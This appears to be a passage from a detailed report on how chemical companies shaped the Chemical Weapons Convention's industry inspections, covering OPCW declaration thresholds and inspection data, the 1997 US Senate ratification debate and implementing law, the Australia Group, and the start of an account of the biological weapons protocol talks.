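Companies may also have favoured wider routine inspections because such inspections make challenge inspections less likely. A company could suffer from the publicity of a challenge even if the inspectors found nothing. The chairman's 1992 note mentions the lower chance of challenges as an advantage of the industry rules. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise expected that governments would rarely "waste" a challenge on a site that inspectors could visit anyway.

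Governments were already discussing wider inspections before the industry made its proposal. The chronology printed with Cooper's article summarises a Canadian study from August 1990, which estimated that the existing draft would require about 600 inspectors. Routine inspection of plants capable of making chemical weapons might require about 200 more. Canada estimated that there were about a thousand such plants, a small fraction of the world's chemical plants, so the scope of these inspections depended heavily on how negotiators defined "capable". Sweden also had a plan for verifying the chemical industry, which Ross, Sams and Wright compared with the draft treaty in a report for the US government.

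Some governments disliked going beyond the draft. In August 1990 Pakistan objected to "ad hoc verification", an additional kind of inspection that other delegations had suggested. It feared that the OPCW's staff would use these visits as disguised challenge inspections, which would politicise the staff's work.

The industry's support in 1991 probably helped mainly because Western governments that wanted wider inspections no longer had to worry that their largest chemical companies would oppose them. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the companies more credit, presenting the expansion of the inspection rules as a response to their proposal. But its account of the proposal draws on articles by Carpenter and Olson, and Olson had been the CMA's spokesman at Canberra. The two are reliable on what the industry asked for, since the delegates they had lobbied could have corrected them, but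 less reliable on how much difference it made.

### Who narrowed the proposal

The US government initially favoured the industry's plan but then became concerned about some highly sensitive military facilities that produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. Under the broad definition, these sites would have had to admit international inspectors routinely. American negotiators therefore pressed for a narrower definition of the plants subject to routine inspection.

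Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, because they thought inspections would harm their young chemical industries. India had raised a related concern in August 1990, when its delegate told the Conference that countries without chemical weapons would be accepting limits on an industry important to their development. The chemical companies and the developing countries had both wanted free trade in chemicals at Canberra, but they now disagreed over how many plants inspectors should be able to visit.

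In its May 1992 letter to the Senate committee, the CMA thanked the committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, for supporting the industry's position on verification. In June the chairman of the Geneva talks reported that delegations still had no consensus on how to monitor "other chemical production facilities", meaning plants outside the three schedules. He wrote a compromise that would let members develop the rules further once the treaty was in operation.

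The final treaty opened considerably more plants to inspection than negotiators had planned before June 1991, though fewer than the industry had requested. The added plants face the mildest inspection rules. Inspectors must give them 120 hours' notice, can stay for only 24 hours, and have managed access to the plant itself. This is close to the companies' offer to open more plants in return for better protection of their secrets.

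The dispute shows that companies sometimes favor more inspection. The CMA opposed wider checks in 1987, when they would have fallen mainly on companies like its members, but supported them in 1991, when they would also have covered rival producers abroad. The US government wanted fewer American sites open to routine inspection because of military secrecy. The Office of Technology Assessment's account of this is fairly credible, since the Office worked for Congress and had no obvious reason to blame the government for a limit that the industry had not requested.

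## What a chemical plant must declare and what inspectors may see

A chemical company's duties under the CWC depend on which chemicals it handles and in what quantities. A plant that makes 12 tonnes a year of one chemical can face a longer and closer inspection than a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of another.

### From company records to the inspection report

Every member has a national authority, the office that collects companies' figures and deals with the OPCW for the government. In Britain this is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. In its guidance to companies, the department says its powers come from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which turned the treaty into British law.

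Governments must report each year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, they must also report the activities planned at their plants at least 60 days before the year begins. If a company later plans additional activities, its government must report them at least five days before they start. Britain filed its report for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its 2026 forecasts for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites on 23 September 2025, according to the UK government.

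A Schedule 2 declaration contains a good deal of commercial information. Under the treaty's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government must give the site's name, owner and address, the plant's main activities, and its production capacity for each Schedule 2 chemical. It must also report how much of each chemical the site made, processed, used, imported and exported, and for what purposes.

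The OPCW receives all of this, but other member governments can request only a list of declared sites with each site's owner, main activities and chemicals. The list omits production capacity, yearly quantities and purposes, the details a competitor would probably most want to know.

Governments also report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with separate import and export figures for each trading partner. This lets the OPCW compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported.

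When the OPCW selects a plant, it notifies the government, which sends officials to escort the inspectors. India's national authority, the NACWC, tells its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts during the inspection.

Inspectors rarely take samples, so they rely mostly on what they can see, read and ask about. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions only six missions with sampling and analysis in 2025, when the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections. At the end of a visit, inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the government and the plant's staff, then write a factual report to which the government can attach comments.

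### The thresholds

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains how the three schedules differ. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also go into weapons, but companies make them in large quantities for important civilian uses.

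A fourth class covers plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are not on any schedule. Inspectors visit these plants because some could switch to making scheduled ones. The treaty sets a lower reporting threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in warfare agents. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* lists an exemption for sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

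| Class | Government must declare above (per year) | OPCW may routinely inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for defence work | Every declared facility | Case by case | Case by case | Under an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | The declared plant and relevant records; other areas under a facility agreement or managed access |
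| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | The declared plant; other areas by agreement |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes at a site, or 30 tonnes at one plant of a chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes at a site, or 200 tonnes at one plant of a chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours | Managed access to the plant; other areas and records by agreement |

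No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, so the first row matters little to most commercial producers.

The treaty text reproduced in acts.co.za's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* gives the reporting threshold for Schedule 3. NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the 200-tonne inspection threshold and describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the reporting ones. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but less than seven for Schedule 3. A site that makes other organic chemicals becomes both reportable and open to inspection once it makes more than 200 tonnes of them.

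The rules also differ in which activities count. For Schedule 2 chemicals, making, processing and consuming all count, so a company that buys 2 tonnes of a chemical with a 1-tonne threshold and turns it into another product has to report it. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, so a company could buy and use 300 tonnes without having to declare its plant. Mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical are generally exempt.

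### An example of a growing plant

Suppose a company has one plant, which makes 5 tonnes a year of a precursor with civilian uses. The precursor is listed in part B of Schedule 2, which has the schedule's highest thresholds. Because theplant makes more than 1 tonne, the company must report to its national authority, which declares the plant to the OPCW. The plant does not face routine inspections, because its output is below the 10-tonne threshold for them, but another state could still ask for a challenge inspection there.

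The company then receives a large order and plans to make 12 tonnes the following year. Its government must include this in the forecast it files by about the start of November. The inspection threshold covers planned as well as past production, so the plant becomes eligible for inspection before it has made any of the extra chemical.

At the first inspection, inspectors assess how much risk the plant poses. They consider, for example, how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, and how easily someone could convert the plant to make toxic chemicals. They normally also draft a facility agreement with the government. The plant can receive at most two Schedule 2 inspections a year.

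The inspectors have to check that the plant isn't making any Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are right, and that no one has diverted the precursor to a prohibited use. Much of this is accounting. If the plant started the year with 1 tonne in storage, made 12 tonnes, sold 9 and used 3 in its own products, 1 tonne should be left. If the inspectors find only 0.4 tonnes, the company has to explain what happened to the other 0.6, perhaps with records of a batch it threw away.

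The company cannot hide the evidence that inspectors need for these checks. The treaty's list of areas they may inspect includes raw material delivery areas, pipes and flow meters, control equipment, and waste-handling areas. The list mentions only the outside of the reaction vessels, in which the chemicals combine. Inspectors can also see records that show where the precursor went. The company could reasonably ask to mask the prices on its invoices, since inspectors don't need them, but it could not mask the quantities.

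The plant has more freedom to protect the rest of its site. If it is developing a new drug in the building next door, its government can limit inspectors' access to that building under the facility agreement, or under managed access if there is no agreement. Staff could cover the drug equipment and put away laboratory notes, but the government would still have to answer the inspectors' questions about the building.

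If orders then fall and the plant goes back to making 5 tonnes a year, it can still be inspected for another three years, because the threshold applies to any of the previous three calendar years. The company therefore cannot avoid inspection by cutting production right after a large order.

Finally, the company opens a second plant on the site to make 250 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical. This exceeds both the 30-tonne reporting threshold and the 200-tonne inspection threshold. At 150 tonnes, the company would have had to report the plant but would not have faced routine inspections of it. Schedule 3 inspections are less demanding than Schedule 2 inspections, but the older plant stays under the Schedule 2 rules, so the company has to prepare for both kinds.

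### How the OPCW selects plants

The OPCW decides which Schedule 2 plants to inspect, and how often, mainly according to risk. It must keep companies from predicting exactly when inspectors will come. It selects plants outside the schedules at random, with weights that spread inspections fairly between regions and reflect what it knows about each site.

The treaty limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 plants and unscheduled plants combined. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 such sites can receive five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, or one for every 50. A plant in a country with a large chemical industry is therefore likely to be inspected less often than a plant elsewhere that poses the same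 risk.

In its annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 200 industry inspections, each at a different site:

| Class | Inspections | Inspector days | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

More than two-thirds of the inspections took place at plants outside the schedules, so the OPCW's present practice resembles what the industry requested in 1991. But each of these inspections takes less than half as much inspector time as a Schedule 2 inspection.

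The OPCW had to reduce the number of inspections during the pandemic, and the number is still recovering. The OPCW planned another 200 for 2025 and was on track to complete them in late November. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would bring it back to the annual target its members set in 2014. By the end of August 2025, it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries since the treaty took effect. China hosted its 500th in 2024, according to UNODA, so it has received about a tenth of the total.

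### Gaps in the system

Routine inspections check what a government has declared, so they are a poor way to find what it has left out. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents and gave them up for destruction. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access and found at least two locations that Syria apparently should have declared. OPCW (2026) reported that the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026. Syria's programme belonged to the state, so the case shows the limits of relying on declarations more than any failure of inspections at commercial plants.

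Challenge inspections were meant to cover undeclared sites, but no member has ever requested one. The OPCW cannot start one itself, so a government has to openly accuse another, and three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection. Governments may also fear embarrassment if the accusation fails, or retaliation from the other side. The threat of a challenge could still deter some violations, but after more than a quarter of a century without one, a violator has reason to doubt that it will ever happen.

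Other weaknesses affect the first step, when companies report to their governments. In his November 2025 statement, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said that 131 members had adopted comprehensive national legislation and 62 had only partial legislation or none. Without a suitable law, a national authority may have no way to make a company report. This probably matters less in countries with hardly any chemical industry, but a company trying to avoid scrutiny might choose one of them.

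Arias also drew attention to chemicals that routine inspections do not cover. Members must declare the riot control agents they hold, such as tear gas, but do not have to accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW therefore cannot verify that only police forces use them. Laboratories have confirmed that samples Ukraine collected near the front line contained one such agent, CS. Arias was also worried about fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, which new technology has made faster, easier and cheaper to produce.

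The OPCW is also short of money. Late payments by its members forced it to spend its entire reserve fund in October 2025, and even a full reserve covers only about five weeks of work. Arias had reason to stress these problems, since he was asking members to approve a new budget at the same meeting, but the late payments were a matter of record.

AI could weaken the schedules by helping people find ways to make a weapon without the listed precursors, but the same tools could help the OPCW anticipate those methods. An OPCW working group considered both possibilities in September 2025 and judged that the immediate risk was limited because making toxic chemicals still required substantial human expertise (*Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working*, 2025).

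### The industry's present position

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) now speaks for the industry at the OPCW. Its members are national and regional trade associations, and supporting the CWC is a condition of membership. In November 2025 the OPCW's member states approved the ICCA's attendance at their annual conference (OPCW 2025).

In a statement to a review of the treaty in May 2023, ICCA promised "steadfast and continuing support" but complained that the selection system sends inspectors back too often to plants that have performed well (ICCA, 2023). It wanted the OPCW to prioritise inspections in countries that had not hosted one for a long time.

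The cap on inspections may explain part of this complaint, because plants in countries with few declared sites can expect inspectors to return sooner. ICCA's proposal would also send inspectors to places they know less about. But sparing plants with good records would make inspections easier to predict, and those plants could still break the rules later. The treaty itself requires repeat inspections of Schedule 2 plants, and their frequency depends partly on earlier results.

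ICCA's other complaint was about transfer discrepancies, which arise when the exporting and importing countries report different amounts for the same trade. A shipment that leaves one country in December and arrives in another in January could cause one even if nobody did anything wrong. ICCA blamed differences in how governments ask companies to report, and suggested tracking chemicals with digital passports or blockchains, which are shared records that are hard to alter. Companies had been testing such a system with the Stimson Center, an American research institute, since 2022. Better tracking would save companies trouble and make real diversions easier to spot among the accidental mismatches.

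ICCA has been less welcoming when the OPCW moves beyond weapons. Cal Dooley, ICCA's council secretary and head of the American Chemistry Council (the CMA's successor), addressed the OPCW's members in 2016. In *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, he argued that the treaty limits the OPCW's role in capacity building (training and practical help for members). He objected in particular to its work on chemical safety and security, which he thought needed a clearer connection to the treaty. He said some of this work could imply that the industry was fundamentally unsafe and that national regulation was inadequate. He added that other international bodies had an established role in chemical safety.

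Dooley had a legal point, because the CWC is a weapons treaty and does not make the OPCW a general safety regulator. But plant security is hard to separate from the treaty's purpose, since toxic chemicals stolen from a badly guarded plant could be used as a weapon. Dooley accepted that the treaty had a role in promoting security, and he offered the OPCW advice on how companies protect their plants. His main concern seems to have been that the OPCW would become another regulator of ordinary chemical production.

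The OPCW has nevertheless continued this work. It has issued guidelines on transporting hazardous chemicals by road and on security at small and medium-sized companies, and in June 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai with the Chinese government on AI and chemical safety and security. In its May 2023 statement, ICCA described Responsible Care, the industry's own health, safety and environmental programme, as complementing the OPCW's efforts to help countries carry out the treaty. It did not repeat Dooley's objection. ICCA may have come to accept the OPCW's safety work, or it may have preferred to use a short statement to ask for fewer repeat inspections.

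## How industry support affected ratification and national law

American plants came under the CWC's rules because the US Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. President Clinton had submitted it in November 1993. Four Senate committees took part in 13 hearings, according to Steven Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing. Supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure of winning it. The CMA had backed the treaty for years by then, but its support was not enough to guarantee approval.

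### The trade penalty for staying out

The CWC limits members' chemical trade with countries that have not joined it. Members had to stop supplying non-members with Schedule 1 chemicals as soon as the treaty took effect. For the first three years, they could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members with an end-use certificate, which stated what the buyer would do with the chemical. From April 2000, they could neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members nor buy from them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) set out these duties for senators. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members still require only a certificate, because the OPCW's members considered a ban in 2002 but did not adopt one.

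Jonathan Tucker explained in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2007) that negotiators intended these rules mainly to penalise countries that stayed out of the treaty. If the Senate rejected it, a German company that bought Schedule 2 chemicals from an American supplier would have to find a supplier in another country. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that the United States itself had insisted on the penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush.

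The amount of trade the United States would have lost depended on enforcement, which each member handles for itself. Tucker reported that fewer than half of the members had the necessary export laws in 2007, and that 184 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals had gone to an unidentified non-member in 2004. But America's largest customers were more likely to enforce the rules. Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members that would begin the day the treaty took effect.

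### The CMA's estimate of lost sales

In September 1996 the CMA estimated that the Schedule 2 ban would affect about $600 million a year in American exports. Its president still cited this figure on 6 March 1997, as Remillard (1997) reported in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*. Four days later the association cut its upper estimate of lost exports to $227 million.

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a leading opponent of the treaty, asked about the change at a hearing on 15 April. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, admitted that the record needed correcting. He said that after reviewing government and industry data, the association now estimated that $500 million to $600 million in combined exports and imports was at risk. The committee published his answers in its hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*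 (1997).

The Senate Republican Policy Committee calculated in *Important Questions Remain* (1997) that $227 million was about 0.38 percent of American chemical exports. The CMA had also estimated that up to $426 million of imports could be affected. The two upper estimates add up to $653 million, which suggests that the CMA had at first described the industry's total trade in these chemicals as exports. The committee argued that American companies could make the imported chemicals themselves and would probably recover their losses in the long run. This is possible, but companies that imported a chemical presumably had a reason, such as a lower price.

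Helms then claimed that one pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the CMA's new figure, and that almost all of those sales went to countries that had not ratified the treaty. The ban would not affect those sales if the United States also stayed out, so the loss would have been much smaller. Webber did not have the numbers and promised a written analysis, but the published record lists it as "unavailable at the time of printing". Helms did not give a source for his claim. Even if he was right, some of those customers could have joined before the Schedule 2 ban began in 2000, and they would have had to stop buying from the United States.

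Supporters were sometimes careless with the number too. Senator John Kerry told the hearing that the industry might lose $600 billion in business, although its total annual sales were about $365 billion.

Webber mainly feared that the Schedule 2 ban would be only "the tip of the iceberg", and that other countries would put up barriers against much of the industry's $61 billion in exports. Helms doubted that Europeans would do this, since foreigners owned almost 30 percent of the CMA's member companies. Germany's announcement gave Webber's fear some basis, but he could not say how much trade was at stake. The only losses anyone had calculated were small for the industry as a whole, though they could have been serious for a company that specialised in Schedule 2 chemicals.

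### The hearing of 15 April 1997

Helms devoted the hearing to the treaty's effects on business, and most witnesses opposed the treaty. Webber, who remarked that he was outnumbered, argued that it would make other countries meet standards the United States already met, and that the industry had a special duty to prevent the misuse of its products. Companies had by then tested the inspection rules in seven full trials, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a sheet by the White House's working group on the treaty.

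Webber also said that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and routine inspections, and most of them belonged to CMA members. This was probably his best argument, because the companies that expected the heaviest burden were asking the Senate to approve the treaty.

Kevin Kearns spoke for the United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies. He objected to the loss of American sovereignty and to the cost. He said a company might fill in the government's form in two and a half hours but could need hundreds of hours to find out whether it used any of the chemicals concerned. He estimated that an inspection would cost $10,000 to $500,000 and warned of fines of up to $50,000.

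Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fitting company with 1,100 employees, said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain. He was so worried about secrecy that he did not let even his machinery suppliers into his plants. After Spears left, Biden said that the company would not be subject to any inspection. This was true of routine inspections, but a challenge inspection can take place at any site. Spears's risk was still very small, because a foreign government would have had to accuse his pipe-fitting company of violating the treaty.

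Bruce Merrifield, an assistant secretary of commerce under Reagan, said that industrial espionage already cost the country between $25 billion and $100 billion a year and that the treaty would "open the floodgates" to more. His figure covered espionage of every kind, and he did not estimate how much inspections would add.

Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had better evidence, from trial inspections organised by the US government. Analysts identified some of the secret ingredients in rocket propellant by testing soil and water from outside the buildings where workers made it. At one chemical plant, similar samples revealed the product and some details of the production process. William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that officials would use managed access to protect trade secrets. Bailey said this would not stop an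 inspector from secretly collecting a sample. The trials support her claim that samples can reveal secrets, but they do not show how often inspectors would try to steal them.

### Who spoke for small companies

Helms argued that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He also cited Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had run a large drug company. Rumsfeld had told the committee a week earlier that big companies could cope with regulation and that regulation could keep smaller competitors out of their markets.

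Reinsch expected about 2,000 sites to report. More than 90 percent of them made only unscheduled organic chemicals and would have to file a three-page form giving little more than their location and a range for their output. About 140 companies would have more to report, and he expected around 40 routine inspections a year at commercial sites.

Some of the disagreement came from exemptions that critics overlooked. Steve Forbes, the publisher, listed brewers, textile makers and plastics companies among the businesses at risk, although the planned rules exempted them. The OPCW's members still had to approve some of these exemptions, which Biden expected them to do on 6 May. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock wrote that reporting on chlorine, ammonia and other common chemicals could cost it $500,000 a year, but admitted in the same letter that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.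 Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, and the rules exempted refineries.

The most convincing complaint came from Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees. Johnson supported the treaty's aims and didn't think its paperwork was unduly burdensome. He worried about inspections because his company made small batches of specialised chemicals by methods it had developed itself. Makers of bulk chemicals, by contrast, can often buy their technology from other firms and compete on scale and location. An inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors could learn the temperature, pressure and catalyst, which were most of what made the product profitable.

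Biden answered that the chance of an inspection was low. Inspections of plants like Dixie's would not begin for three years, and after that the treaty would cap inspections in the United States at 20 a year. Reinsch promised to help Dixie negotiate what inspectors could see. Johnson asked whether the cap might rise. Biden first said that this would need the Senate's approval, then conceded that it might not. He wrote to Johnson in May that an increase was possible in theory but highly unlikely.

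Both sides claimed the support of small business. The National Federation of Independent Business denied opposing the treaty and said its members would not be affected. Bowman counts this statement as an endorsement, but it did not express support for the treaty. Kearns called the federation's view irrelevant because many of its members were businesses such as lunch counters and insurance agencies.

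The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association is better evidence for the supporters, since its 260 members made chemicals and were typically small. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes the association's letter endorsing ratification. A third of the CMA's members also had sales below $100 million. But an association can endorse a treaty even when its members, or executives within one company, disagree about it. Sterling Chemicals' vice chairman had just signed the CMA board's letter in favour of the treaty when Bailey read out a letter from the company's president saying that inspections would cost it at least $200,000 and expose its secrets.

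### Why the treaty passed

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so it had seven more votes than the minimum.

The CMA's position had not changed since September 1996, when supporters feared defeat. But the treaty was now about to take effect, on 29 April, with or without the United States, and a country that had not joined would have no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. Clinton had also made ratification a priority in his State of the Union address. After long negotiations, the White House and senators agreed on 28 conditions for approval. Senators voted to remove five others that were still in dispute.

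Some of the bargaining had little to do with chemicals. John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Helms was using the treaty to press for changes at the United Nations and for a merger of American foreign-policy agencies. Holum's account may be partisan, but if it was right, no concession to chemical companies could have satisfied Helms.

The US military had already given up much of what the treaty would take away. Congress had ordered the destruction of older chemical weapons in 1985. The United States at first wanted to keep 500 tonnes of chemical agent until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. President Bush dropped this demand in 1991 and chose to rely on conventional forces to deter chemical attacks, partly because of the Gulf War. These decisions made ratification easier, although three former defense secretaries testified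 that the treaty was unverifiable. Senator Chuck Hagel told the hearing that national security mattered far more to him than commerce.

The CMA's support probably mattered most because it countered the argument that the treaty would hurt business. Its president said that whenever he visited senators, they acted surprised that the chemical industry was in favour. If the CMA had joined the opposition, Helms could have presented the companies facing the most inspections as witnesses against the treaty, and a loss of eight votes would have defeated it. Industry support may therefore have been necessary, but the deadline and the negotiated conditions explain the change after September 1996 much better.

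### The conditions and the 1998 law

The Senate put its conditions in the resolution approving the treaty. In May 1997 it also passed a bill applying the treaty to companies. Supporters who disliked parts of the bill hoped to change them in negotiations with the House of Representatives, but the negotiations never took place. The House attached the text to a bill on Iranian missile sanctions, which Clinton vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress then included the text unchanged in a large spending act in October 1998.

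| Provision | Where it appears | What it does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Resolution and law | Requires a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection, or an administrative warrant for a routine one, if the owner refuses entry | A judge might find too little evidence for a challenge |
| Samples | Resolution and law | Stops the OPCW from sending samples to laboratories abroad | Inspectors lose an independent check |
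| Refusal | Law, section 237 | Lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security | The treaty gives no such right |
| Compensation | Law, section 213 | Lets companies claim against the US government for secrets lost through OPCW staff | Companies need too little proof |
| By-products | Law, section 253 | Exempts incidental by-products and waste streams from reporting and inspection | The wording is too broad and rules out a useful kind of sampling |
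| Contractors | Law, sections 212 and 238 | Stops the government from requiring its contractors to give up constitutional rights | Routine inspections could become harder |

The law also restricted what information officials could collect and set penalties for disclosing it without permission. Senators specified in the resolution how the United States should respond if the OPCW leaked a company's secrets.

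The CMA does not seem to have been the main force behind the strictest provisions. Webber told the hearing that the treaty already gave companies the protection they needed. Bowman reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee added the sections that worried the treaty's supporters, including the ban on exporting samples and the president's right of refusal. The president can use that right only on national security grounds, so a company could not rely on it merely to protect a trade secret. The by-products exemption was meant to help paper manufacturers in particular.

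Companies also benefited from the concentration limits that the OPCW's members set for mixtures. Companies may export a product to a non-member state if it contains no more than 1 percent of a chemical in part A of Schedule 2, or 10 percent of one in part B. Products with up to 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical need no end-use certificate. Biden said a proposed 30 percent limit for declaring Schedule 3 chemicals would keep makers of soap and cosmetics out of the system. These limits exempt many ordinary products, but they can also let through large quantities of the listed chemicals. A 100-tonne shipment containing 9 percent of a part B chemical would hold 9 tonnes of it, which a buyer might be able to extract.

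### Which provisions weakened verification

The president's right to refuse challenge inspections did the most damage in principle, because a government hiding weapons could also claim that an inspection threatened its security. No president has had a challenge inspection to refuse.

The American ban on sending samples abroad affects a more ordinary part of an inspection, the analysis of samples. Negotiators had already limited outside laboratories to questions that analysis at the site could not answer. Under the ban, only laboratories inside the United States can analyze samples to answer those questions, and another government might not trust their findings.

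The warrant requirement is easier to defend. The treaty lets members implement it in accordance with their own constitutions, and American courts would probably have insisted on some protection against unreasonable searches anyway. Bailey argued that a state requesting a challenge inspection did not have to supply enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so an American company could block the inspection and other countries would then use the same excuse. Biden replied that the treaty's drafters did not intend to allow frivolous challenges, and that requiring a warrant was consistent with this. Even so, a judge might not accept the grounds that a requesting state must give.

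Supporters of the treaty feared that other governments would copy the American exemptions, particularly the right of refusal. Bowman reported this fear in 2003 but named no country that had copied them. Other states objected most clearly to a different American policy, the continued control of chemical exports to countries that had joined the treaty.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among exporting countries to coordinate controls on chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could be used to make weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq and Iran had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western suppliers, and grew from 15 participants to 39 by 2007. The CWC's trade penalties apply only to non-members, but participants in the Group may also refuse exports to a CWC member they suspect of running a weapons programme. In 2007 the Group's list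 included 63 precursor chemicals, 24 of which were not on the CWC's schedules.

Developing countries had wanted the Group abolished. To save the treaty negotiations, Australia promised on the Group's behalf in August 1992 that participants would review their controls, aiming to remove them for CWC members in full compliance. Some American companies also hoped for looser controls. Will Carpenter, who had led the CMA's work on the treaty, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty could lead to them.

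Helms used Carpenter's remark to suggest that the industry wanted the treaty for the sake of trade. Webber acknowledged that the CMA had joined a coalition letter supporting a bill to reduce export controls. He denied wanting to remove controls on precursors but hoped a single system under the CWC could eventually replace the existing controls.

The Senate made it less likely that the Australia Group would loosen its export controls. It required the president to obtain assurances from the Group's participants that the CWC's article on free trade was compatible with continued controls, and to report every year that the Group was still effective. Ratification protected companies from the CWC's trade penalties but did not bring the looser controls that some had hoped for. After the attacks of September 2001, the Group tightened its rules. Participants had to control even unlisted items that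 appeared to be linked to a weapons programme, and could no longer approve a sale that another participant had refused.

Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan argued that these controls discriminated against CWC members and broke the treaty's promise of free trade for peaceful purposes. The Group's defenders answered that the treaty also forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that participants refused less than 0.5 percent of export requests. The Harvard Sussex Program's bulletin noted that this figure understates the controls' effect, because companies often drop a doubtful sale after talking informally with officials.

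Jean du Preez, a former South African diplomat, thought resentment of the Group might help explain why fewer than half of the CWC's members had adopted comprehensive national laws by 2007. Many governments also lacked the money and staff to monitor chemical trade, which is at least as likely an explanation. Most members have since adopted such laws, so any resentment did not stop them.

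## What the drug industry asked for in the biological protocol, and why the United States rejected it

When the Senate approved the CWC in April 1997, diplomats in Geneva had already spent more than two years negotiating the BWC protocol, a comparable system for biological weapons. About 55 states took part, and Tibor Tóth of Hungary chaired the talks. PhRMA accepted the draft's declarations and investigations on certain conditions but opposed its non-challenge visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft, and a reporter asked the chief US negotiator the same day whether drug industry lobbying was the reason.

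### How the protocol would have worked at a vaccine plant

Tucker explained that a company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin has to produce a large quantity of the toxin and then inactivate it with a solution of formaldehyde and water. The inactivation comes late in the process, so until then the plant does much the same work as a weapons factory.

The company's government would declare the plant every year. In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, a briefing on what the talks meant for industry, Dando examined the draft of July 1998, when negotiators still disagreed about much of the wording. Under that draft the company would list its vaccines, mark on a standard form which dangerous agents it handled, and answer yes-or-no questions about work such as genetic modification. It would give many quantities only as ranges, such as thousands or tens of thousands of litres of culture medium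 a year. The negotiators meant to keep trade secrets out of the forms because the forms would go to every member, unlike most of the data the OPCW collects.

Makers of food, drinks and soap would generally be exempt. Dando expected each country to declare tens of sites, which would mean 1,600 to 3,200 worldwide.

In a random visit, at most four or six inspectors (negotiators had not settled which) would spend up to 48 hours checking the plant against its declaration. They could interview staff, look at equipment and audit records. They could have samples only if the company offered them, and the company's own staff would do the testing. The host could also use managed access, under rules almost identical to the CWC's. Dando expected about 80 visits a year to sites other than biodefence laboratories. At that rate, a declared plant would be visited once every 20 to 40 years on average.

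A clarification visit would address a specific doubt about a declaration. For example, if a company advertised a vaccine that was missing from its declaration, another state could ask for an explanation, and inspectors might visit the plant if the answer did not resolve the doubt.

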